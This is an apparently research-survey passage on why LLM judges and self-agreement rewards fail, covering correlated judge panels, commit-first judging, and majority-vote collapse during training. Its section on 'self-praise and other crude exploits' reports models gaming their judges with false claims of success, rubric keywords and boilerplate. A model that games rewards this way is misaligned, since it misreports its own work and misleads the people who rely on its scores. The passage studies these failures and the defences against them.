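Zhou explains these results with a simple model. Each wrong answer has a plausibility $s$, and judge $i$ accepts it with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises. Given $s$, the judges decide independently. A panel that requires unanimity then accepts a wrong answer with probability

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\prod_i q_i(s)\right] \;\ge\; \prod_i \mathbb{E}_s\left[q_i(s)\right].$$

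The right-hand side is the rate for a panel whose members make unrelated mistakes. The real panel can't do better, because an answer plausible enough to fool one judge is more likely to fool the others.

Suppose that half of the wrong answers are plausible, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge alone then accepts half of all wrong answers. Suppose also that the panel accepts an answer only when all three judges do. If their mistakes were unrelated, the panel would accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but it accepts 36.5% because the judges tend to accept the same plausible ones. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the panel accepts 73%.

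Majority votes and weighted votes also have this problem. Zhou proves that it affects every rule that accepts when all the judges accept and never changes an acceptance to a rejection because of an extra vote to accept. Wherever every $q_i(s)$ is close to 1, all such rules accept almost every answer.

The argument assumes that the same plausibility sways every judge in the same direction. A judge that actually adds 5, 8 and 28 breaks this assumption, because it rejects 31 however well the solution reads. If the panel must be unanimous, one such judge would make it reliable on that question, and the other members would contribute little.

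Panels can still reduce the number of wrong answers accepted. Among programs from an untrained Qwen3-1.7B that failed their tests, a panel of three accepted 16.4%, compared with 25.7% for its strictest member and 44.5% for Qwen3-1.7B itself. The panel's rate was still about 2.4 times what it would have been if its members had made mistakes independently, and nobody had yet trained the generator to fool the panel.

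### Making the judge answer first

Zhou tried to fix this with a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer when uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers, although the same model solved 93% of these problems when it worked alone. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which seeing an answer biases the judge's own view of the problem.

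In commit-first judging, the judge must write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, and it accepts the generator's answer only if the two match. The generator's answer stays in the prompt throughout. This method lowered the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012, which means the judge accepted one of roughly 90 wrong answers instead of about 65. A Llama-3.1-8B judge improved almost as much. Its false-positive rate was 0.035, and its discrimination rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

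Zhou's test changes two things at once. The judge has to write its own answer first, and a strict match replaces its verdict. Without the matching rule, a judge might work out 41, look at the solution that ends in 31, and still accept it. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing the anchor. For a developer whose answers can be matched, the remedy is the same either way.

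Other research suggests that prompts are a weak defence against anchoring. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of a system that screens cryptocurrency transactions, cites evidence that step-by-step reasoning, reflection and instructions to ignore a numerical hint all fail to remove its effect. It therefore changes the system's structure rather than the prompt. Showing the judge more of the generator's work can make wrong answers more convincing. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a Qwen3-8B judge often switched from rejecting a wrong answer to accepting it when shown the reasoning behind it, while stronger judges did so much less often. Earlier grades can also act as an anchor, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), so a loop that shows the judge its previous self-scores adds another source of bias.

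### How far the guarantee goes

Commit-first judging has a ceiling on its false-positive rate. Let $y$ be the generator's answer and $z$ the judge's own. The judge accepts only if $z = y$, so if $y$ is wrong, it can accept only when $z$ is wrong too. The false-positive rate is therefore

$$F = P(z = y \mid y \text{ wrong}) \;\le\; P(z \text{ wrong} \mid y \text{ wrong}) = 1 - c,$$

where $c$ is the judge's solving accuracy on the questions that the generator got wrong. With $c = 0.93$, the ceiling is 7%. The measured rate was lower because the judge has to make exactly the same mistake as the generator, and most problems can go wrong in many ways.

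A developer would normally measure $c$ by having the judge solve the questions alone. That figure applies to commit-first judging only if seeing the generator's answer doesn't influence the judge's own answer. The safest way to ensure this is blind solving, in which the judge never sees the generator's answer and a program compares the two. On the full test set, blind solving with Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before training and 1.0% after. It accepted 97% of right answers.

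Zhou also used blind solving as the reward. Over three runs with Qwen3-4B, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In three runs with Gemma as the generator and Qwen3-4B as the solver, the pass rate stayed almost equal to accuracy. But the models didn't get better at mathematics. In the Gemma run that Zhou audited on the full test set, accuracy went from 19.4% to 17.7%. Even using the answer key as the reward had raised Qwen's accuracy by only 3 points, so two rounds on 128 questions each may be too little training for much improvement.

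A more serious problem for same-model loops is that the solver in these experiments was far more accurate than the generator, partly because the generator had to answer without reasoning. In the Gemma runs, the blind solver could reason and had up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. A developer who lets the judge reason would probably let the generator reason too. The remaining wrong answers would then be to questions the model gets wrong even with reasoning, and a judge with the same weights would often get them wrong as well. If it solved only 30% of them on a second attempt, up to 70% of the wrong answers could be accepted. Zhou acknowledges that the guarantee weakens when the solver's and generator's errors are strongly correlated.

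### Choosing the best of 16 programs

Selecting by the judge's verdict can inflate the judge's acceptance rate without any training, much as it inflated the self-scores of the revised translations. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, had the same model select one it accepted, and ran the selected programs against hidden tests. The judge's acceptance rate was 20 points higher than the true pass rate with one program per problem, and 58.8 points higher with 16 to choose from. The judge approved about 88% of the selected programs, but only 29% passed the tests, compared with 27% without selection.

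Here too, more candidates mean more chances for a mistake. Suppose that the generator can't solve a problem at all and that the judge accepts each failing program with probability 0.2. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 failing programs gets through is

$$1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97.$$

It is more surprising that selection improved the programs so little, because this judge accepted working programs much more often than failing ones. Much of that difference probably arose because the judge accepted more programs on easy problems, where more programs work.

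The judge's instructions also had a large effect. When Llama-3.1-8B selected from the same programs, its acceptance rate was 10.6 points below the true pass rate under a strict prompt and 72.2 points above it under a lenient one. Under either kind of prompt, Llama could barely tell working programs from failing ones.

Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so Zhou adapted commit-first judging by having the judge outline its own solution before scoring. This reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Requiring a complete program instead of an outline gave similar results.

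### When the judge's own answer is wrong

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports the same pattern on other tasks. Judges that used their own answer as a reference became more accurate on questions they had answered correctly and less accurate on questions they had got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because the two share some wrong answers, and understate the accuracy of stronger ones. As a generator improves beyond its judge, grading by match with the judge's own answer would increasingly penalise right answers that the judge couldn't find.

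In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the method with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds. Each program's score combined its results on some visible tests with Claude Opus 4.8's verdict, and the two best programs seeded the next round. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

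One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. With an ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed the hidden tests. They merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which don't touch. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. With commit-first judging, no such programs appeared in either run.

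On a second task, reading durations from text, commit-first judging raised the number of bad programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted malformed durations, and in one run the generator's programs ended up with the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's program, 0.667.

Gozel could have predicted this by first asking each judge to solve the tasks, which cost a few pence. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts and solved the interval task in one of three. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 bad programs out of 96. Opus's perfect result on intervals may have been partly luck, because each run depends on a single solution the judge writes at the start.

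The study covers only four small tasks, two of which were too easy to show any effect, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges. The study's survey of existing software is easier to check. Of 24 default judge prompts in eight popular evaluation frameworks, none used commit-first judging. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the answer already in view, the approach under which Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

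### Self-praise and other crude exploits

Commit-first judging needs an answer that can be matched or tested, which most open-ended tasks lack. Models trained on open-ended tasks have also learned much simpler ways to get high scores from a judge.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action. During reinforcement learning, the model began adding remarks to its predictions, such as that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly, and repeating key terms from the judge's prompt. The judge was a separate language model, so shared weights were not the cause. The Qwen team based part of the reward on rule-based checks and had the judge require an exact match wherever only one output was possible, so self-praise earned no reward in those cases. They also hid the model's reasoning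 from the judge.

Such remarks can raise scores greatly. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions, with a separate Qwen3-32B judge scoring the answers against rubrics. One model had first learned to imitate answers written to satisfy the rubrics. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for mentioning the rubric or their own merits. One of them claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the criteria, and it received a perfect score without giving the derivation the question asked for.

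When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims and had it regrade the flagged responses, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model that had instead started with a teacher guiding it token by token on its own answers was flagged only 1.7% of the time, and its score hardly changed.

Prompt optimisation can produce the same kind of exploit without changing the weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser identified keywords that a judge favoured and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them.

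A text search can find these exploits, and clearer instructions helped the judge in *OPD Before RL* discount them. Neither method would catch the errors in Zhou's experiments, where the wrong answers contained no flattery or unusual wording, so developers who filter out self-praise still have to check whether the answers are right.

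## Why rewarding agreement locks in the model's first preference

Self-praise can raise a score only if a judge reads it. Some training methods avoid this problem by using no judge and computing the reward from the answers the model samples, or from the probabilities it gives them.

### Rewards without a written verdict

The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which rewards every sample that matches the most common final answer. That answer is called the majority answer even if it has less than half the votes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, divide such rewards into those that measure agreement between samples and those that measure the model's confidence. The main ones are:

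| Reward | What a sample earns |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 |
| Agreement | The probability that another sample gives the same answer |
| Log-probability | The logarithm of the probability of its text, often averaged over tokens |
| Probability | The probability of its whole text |
| Token entropy | Minus the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions |
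| Self-certainty | The average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's next-token distributions |

Agreement rewards need final answers that a program can compare, so they suit mathematics better than essays. Confidence rewards work on any text, but they also depend on how the model words and pads its answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token text has a probability of 0.12, and a 200-token text has a probability of less than one in a billion. Rewarding raw probability therefore strongly favours short answers.

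Rewarding agreement resembles using a judge that shares the generator's weights, because the model's false beliefs affect both the answers and the grading. If a false belief makes the model give a particular wrong answer most of the time, that answer wins the vote and is rewarded.

Majority-vote rewards have no written verdict for flattery to influence and no grading standard that can become more lenient. But a judge that writes verdicts can sometimes reject the model's favourite answer, for example by redoing a sum and getting a different result, while a majority vote always accepts it. When that answer is wrong, the vote rejects every right answer, so its true-positive rate on that question is zero.

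### What a full update does

The effect on a single question follows from the KL-penalised objective. Let $\pi$ be the current model, which also serves as the reference copy, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$, held fixed during the update. For any new model $\pi'$, the objective equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

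where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best new model is $\pi^*$.

He and colleagues apply this to the majority vote. Samples with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probability is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. The other samples have a reward of 0 and keep their weight until $Z$ rescales everything. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer before the update, its probability afterwards is

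$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ therefore grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ with every full update.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the model gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Over three full updates, the probability of the leading answer rises to about 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93.

This calculation does not depend on which answer is correct. Accuracy on the question rises from 40% to 93% if the leading answer is right, but falls from 35% to 4% if the runner-up is right. In the second case, 16 samples would almost certainly include the right answer at least once before training, but the chance drops to about 48% after three updates and about 3% after six.

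The example uses each new model as the reference for the next update. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting model, the probability would stop at 0.64, because every update would have the same majority answer and so the same $\pi^*$. But a fixed reference helps only when the penalty is strong. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability would stop above 0.9999.

### The sharpening theorem

Real training takes small steps towards $\pi^*$ and holds a new vote after each one. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1, under two assumptions:

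1. The same answer wins every vote.
2. Every update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance from $p$ to $p'$.

Once $p$ is close to 1, each update shrinks the remaining distance $1-p$ to at most about

$$1 - \eta\left(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\right)$$

times its previous size. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 0.37 for full updates and 0.94 for updates that cover a tenth of the distance. The paper's main statement of the theorem assumes only that $p$ rises at every step, which isn't enough, because a rising probability could level off at 80%. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition given here.

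He and colleagues tested the theorem by training a model separately on each of four problems from MATH-500, a subset of the MATH questions, with 1,024 samples per vote. On every problem, the answer that was most common at the start kept its lead throughout. These answers' shares of the samples rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

Votes in training usually use far fewer samples, so the same answer may not win every time. In the example above, if the remaining 25% of samples are scattered over many answers, the runner-up gets more votes than the leader in about 36% of groups of 8, 30% of groups of 64 and 3% of groups of 1,024. When two answers are about equally common at the start, luck in the early votes can decide which one training locks in.

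Majority-vote training can suppress even a right answer that is often ahead at first. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong under this training. The right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the final third of training. Once the model had begun to get a problem wrong, it rarely returned to the right answer.

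### Confidence rewards

The same mechanism applies to other rewards. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, a full update gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta},$$

so the likelier answer increases its lead whenever it earns the higher reward. Under the log-probability reward it always does. If each answer is a single text and the reward isn't averaged over tokens, a full update with $\beta = 1$ squares every probability and rescales the results:

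| Full updates | Majority vote: leader | Majority vote: runner-up | Log-probability: leader | Log-probability: runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |

Training with the log-probability reward starts slowly because the two leading answers earn almost the same reward, but it overtakes training with the majority vote as the difference between their rewards grows.

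For rewards other than the majority vote, He and colleagues only sketch a proof. They exclude self-certainty because an unlikely text can also consist of tokens chosen from sharply peaked distributions. Token entropy seems to have the same problem, although the sketch includes it. Suppose the model starts with token A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. After A the next token is certain, while after B two tokens are equally likely. The text starting with A has a probability of 10% and the two starting with B have 45% each, but the A text earns the higher reward. Training on token entropy can therefore favour a predictable continuation over the most likely answer.

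A small experiment supports this account when the reward is log-probability. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, and checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest next token. For 22 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether that answer was right. Two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. Such changes are possible because picking the likeliest token at each step doesn't always produce the text with the highest reward.

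### A claim that repetition overcomes a poor start

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion from a similar set-up. In each round $t$, the model writes $n$ pairs of answers, and the reward for each answer is the model's own log-probability, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. A method related to DPO then trains the next model to match the differences in reward. The paper proves that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over repeated rounds.

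They measure the quality of the start by a condition number,

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_0^*(x)$ is the starting model's most likely answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 2. For long texts it can be enormous. A text of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each gives nearly 38,000, even though the model is fairly sure of every token. Fu and colleagues show that there are cases where a single round is unreliable unless $n$ is much larger than $\kappa_0$.

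The result for repeated rounds needs two more quantities. The minimum confidence $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, again over all prompts and rounds. Both have to be above zero. The best model for the objective must also be among those that training can reach, and the KL penalty must be weak. Let $q_T(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its favourite answer to prompt $x$ after $T$ rounds. Under these conditions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

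$$P_x\big[q_T(x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{nc}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. The $\kappa_0$ term on the right accounts for the poor start and shrinks quickly as $T$ grows.

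However, the definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $1/\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)$ can't exceed $1/c$ on any prompt, and neither can its average $\kappa_0$. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that remains, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Defining $c$ only over later rounds would avoid this, but the theorem would then assume that training soon makes the model confident, which is close to its conclusion.

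The bound is also informative only with a lot of data. If every prompt had three answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the bound for $\delta = 0.1$ would fall below 100% only with more than about 14,000 pairs per round, ignoring the constants and logarithmic factors.

$q_T$ is the probability of the answer the model itself prefers, whether or not that answer is correct. If the model prefers 17 and the right answer is 19, the theorem's criterion for success is met when the probability of 17 passes 90%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't fit any outside preference, but they also present the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its biases. The result doesn't protect against a bias in the model's preferred answer.

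This theorem is consistent with the sharpening theorem, because both describe a model concentrating on an answer it already prefers, which is correct only if that preference is. The theorem doesn't explain the gains of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, which took its scores from written grades instead of log-probabilities.

### How strong exploration has to be

Developers often try to prevent this concentration with exploration, which here means any term in the reward or loss that keeps probability spread over several answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong such a term has to be for a single question.

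In their simplest case, the question has $n$ possible answers, and answer $i$ earns the agreement reward $p_i$, its own probability. A smoothing term of strength $\lambda$ pulls every answer towards the same probability, $1/n$. Each answer has an adjustable score $z_i$, and a higher score means a higher probability. On average, training changes the scores at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + \lambda\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Big).$$

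The reward term raises answers that are more likely than the average sampled answer, and the smoothing term lowers answers above $1/n$.

Suppose that one answer leads with probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate to zero gives the strength at which the two effects balance:

$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M).$$

With weaker smoothing the lead grows, and with stronger smoothing it shrinks. For ten answers, smoothing has to exceed these strengths to remove the lead completely:

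| Leader's probability at the start | Strength needed |
|---|---|
| Just above 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.27 |
| 50% or more | 0.28 |

Below a strength of 0.10, only collapsed states are stable, so even a tiny lead grows. Above about 0.28, only the uniform state is stable, with every answer at 10%. In between, the outcome depends on the starting shares. At a strength of 0.20, a leader that starts at 20% falls back to 10%, but one that starts at 30% climbs to about 76% and stays there. Hwang and Hwang count any state with a lasting leader as collapsed, even if the other answers survive. Collapse is easiest to prevent early, before any answer has built up a large lead.

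A model in a uniform state has avoided collapse, but it has lost all its information about which answers are more plausible.

The thresholds also depend on the reward. For a majority vote over groups of 16, they are 0.36 and 0.77, so a setting that works for one reward may fail for another. TTRL's usual KL penalty has a strength of 0.001, which a rough comparison suggests is hundreds of times too weak to prevent collapse. The comparison is rough because this penalty pulls towards the starting model, not towards a uniform distribution. Raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast the model collapses.

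### Where a bonus for rare answers enters

A bonus for rare answers also encourages exploration. If $N$ of the $G$ samples in a group share an answer, each gets an extra $-w\log(N/G)$, where $w$ is the strength of the bonus. The strength needed depends on whether the developer adds the bonus before or after GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation.

Near collapse, a typical group that still affects training has $G-1$ samples with the leading answer and one with a different answer. The leading samples earn 1 from the vote and $w\log\frac{G}{G-1}$ from the bonus. The odd one out earns 0 from the vote and $w\log G$ from the bonus, so its total is higher if

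$$w\log(G-1) > 1.$$

For groups of 8, this means a strength above 0.514. If the developer adds the bonus before the division, GRPO rescales the vote and the bonus together, so the threshold stays the same.

If the developer adds the bonus after GRPO normalizes the rewards, GRPO rescales only the vote reward. Seven rewards of 1 and one of 0 have a standard deviation of 0.33, so dividing by it makes the difference between a 1 and a 0 three times as large. For a model that has already collapsed, the bonus therefore needs three times the strength, about 1.55, to outweigh that difference.

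Preventing collapse takes somewhat less strength when the model still gives several answers, because its rewards vary more and the division magnifies them less. For free-form answers in groups of 8, the required strength is about 1.38, or 2.7 times the threshold before the division. This factor is between 2.3 and 3.2 for group sizes from 8 to 64. These figures come from exact calculations for cases with one leading answer and the rest equally likely, so they may not hold for every distribution.

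### The test on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems for 200 steps, in groups of 8. They used the answer key to choose problems so that the most common answer was wrong on about half. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of the samples that contained an answer gave the same one, and left out problems that were already close to that threshold at the start.

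Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed by the end, depending on the random seed. A bonus of 0.6 added before the division cut this to at most 2% in all six runs. The same bonus added after the division left 62% to 77% collapsed. Hwang and Hwang varied the bonus strength and found that the threshold lay between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it. These ranges contain the predicted values of 0.514 and 1.375.

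The effect on accuracy was mixed:

| | Right on one try | At least 1 of 32 right | Majority of 32 right | Best of 32, chosen by a separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | 81.6% | 53.7% | 60.3% |
| No bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Bonus of 0.6 before the division | 36.5% | 71.0% | 51.8% | 56.9% |
| Bonus of 0.6 after the division | 48.7% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 52.8% |

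Ordinary majority-vote training raised single-attempt accuracy from 35.4% to 48.1%, closer to the 53.7% that a vote over 32 samples had reached before training. The benefit of this sharpening is that the model now gives in one attempt the answer that used to take a vote. If nothing changes which answers are most common, single-attempt accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy of the original vote.

With the bonus, the trained model got at least one right answer in 32 samples (pass@32) on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it. That was still about 11 points below the untrained model. Accuracy on one try (pass@1) was 11.6 points lower with the bonus than without it, and barely above the untrained model's. A stronger bonus of 0.8 raised pass@32 to 76.2%, but pass@1 was only 24.3%, and one of the three runs stopped giving answers in the required format.

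The last column shows how well a separate model, which scores reasoning steps, can pick out the right answers that remain among the samples. It chose better answers from the samples of the model trained with the bonus than from those of the model trained without it, and the best answers from the untrained model's samples. For a developer who can generate 32 samples and has such a selector, this training would have made the chosen answers worse on these problems.

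Exploration treats all answers alike, so it can't favor the right one. Hwang and Hwang prove that it can't change the order of the answers' probabilities on a single question. If two answers ever became equally likely, the reward and the bonus would treat them identically, so they would stay equally likely. Running the equations backwards shows that they must also have been equally likely from the start. An answer that starts behind another can therefore never catch up. If the right answer has a 5% probability and a wrong one has 60%, a bonus can keep the right answer from disappearing, but putting it in the lead takes a signal that distinguishes right from wrong, such as a test or a verifier.

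### What a single question leaves out

All these results assume that each question has its own weights. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) criticises sharpening theories for leaving out how problems affect one another during training. Hwang and Hwang saw this effect when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. With the majority reward, the model came to prefer the same letter on every question, and its accuracy was 12%, close to guessing. In related runs, the leading letter on some questions also changed after collapse, which the single-question theory rules out.

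Other questions in a batch can also help, so *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) analyses whole batches to explain when majority-vote rewards can replace checked answers. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that sharpening alone can't be expected to turn a wrong majority into a right one, or to produce right answers where the model had none. Yet its own training method, also based on the model's consensus, raised majority-vote accuracy by 2.4 to 3.3 points on four hard tests. On two years of the AIME competition, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 attempts rose by 10.0 and 16.7 points, or only three and five problems out of 30 each year.

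## Why self-agreement training fails on large problem sets

Training on agreement often improves a model at first and then ruins it, which the theory for a single question doesn't predict. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 sampled answers to each. For comparison, they repeated the training but rewarded correct answers instead.

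The tests used problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, an easier American competition. With each of the three training sets, majority-vote training roughly doubled average accuracy at its best point. Majority-vote training on 12,000 problems from MATH or on 919 older AIME problems did about as well as training on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy with training on correct answers kept improving.

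One pass through the DAPO problem set takes about 1,090 steps, so accuracy peaked before the model had seen every problem once. When the model collapsed, its reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, it gave the answer 1 to every problem, along with incoherent text. These samples earn the full reward because they all match the majority answer.

Sharpening would have made the model settle on whichever answer it initially gave most often to each problem, right or wrong. It doesn't explain why the model ended up giving the same answer to problems whose most common answers had differed.

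### A decline that tuning only delays

He et al. looked for settings that avoid the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with 64 problems per step and 8 samples per problem. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training on correct answers, but later its reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

They then changed one setting at a time:

| Change | Result with the majority-vote reward |
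|---|---|
| 16 samples per problem instead of 8 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 32 samples per problem | Collapse within 180 steps |
| Many small updates from one batch of samples | Collapse within 20 steps |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | Collapse delayed by about 40 steps |

Small updates are harmful because each one changes the model, so later updates rely on answers and votes from an outdated version. The harm from more samples is less intuitive, since a larger vote is more reliable, but He et al. suggest that it also strengthens the majority's signal, so the model converges sooner.

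Even with the most stable settings combined, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. The researchers suggest that the decline may reflect a fundamental limit, but they tested only one model on one set of problems in this extended run.

The rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined gradually and didn't collapse within one pass. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, as expected.

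Rewards that average over tokens led to repetition instead. For example, if an answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text with an average of −0.01, the overall average rises to about −0.13. The answer earns a higher reward without being any better. He and colleagues suggest that dividing by length would probably fix the bias towards short answers, but average log-probability already divides by length, and it led to repetition in their own results.

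### Gains from wrongly answered problems

He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, and the model's answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only 3 of them. On the two that went from wrong to right, the sample with the highest reward was usually right during training. On the one that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong.

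He and colleagues also trained the model on each of six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training then went from wrong to right, but the same two had also done so when the model trained on them directly. The model was evidently close to getting them right, and becoming more confident in general may have been enough to solve them.

A larger test used 32 DAPO problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the votes in training matched the correct answer, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

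According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest comes from the other problems in the batch, which change the same weights. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the problems analysed had a wrong majority answer. By the paper's estimate, the combined update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

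Wrong votes do little harm if they push the weights in unrelated directions. A hundred equal pushes add up to a hundred times one push if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated. In the paper's measurements on five models before training, the average majority-vote update, corrected for sampling noise, pointed in the same direction as the average update from correct answers, within the margin of error.

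The paper also includes a test with deliberately corrupted rewards, which shows that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. Flipping up to 30% of the correct rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, destroyed it.

This may also explain a result that sharpening alone cannot produce. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without answers. Its accuracy on one try reached 68.1%, while a vote over 1,024 samples had given 50.8% before training. The difference is about five problems, so the model's most common answer must have changed on some of them.

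Self-agreement training and training on correct answers can lead to different results in the long run, even though their updates are similar. In the paper's runs, training on correct answers still performed better by the end. Small errors in the same direction can also build up over many steps.

### Why 128 problems were safe and 512 were not

He and colleagues tested the effect of size by training on random subsets of DAPO. Every run had 600 steps with 32 problems each, so the model trained on the same number of examples in total:

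| Problems in the set | Average visits to each problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1 | Collapse |

The pattern held in repeat runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems, using three random seeds. The model trained on 32 problems soon gave almost unanimous answers, but its accuracy stayed high.

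Shafayat and colleagues had seen the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggested that a small set runs out of training signal. Once all 32 samples for a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so the problem no longer changes the weights. A large set still has problems on which the samples disagree, so training continues to push the model toward agreement.

He and colleagues proposed that training on small problem sets changes the model only locally, while training on large ones shifts its behaviour as a whole. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The difference fits their proposal, but a twofold gap doesn't explain why one model kept working and the other failed.

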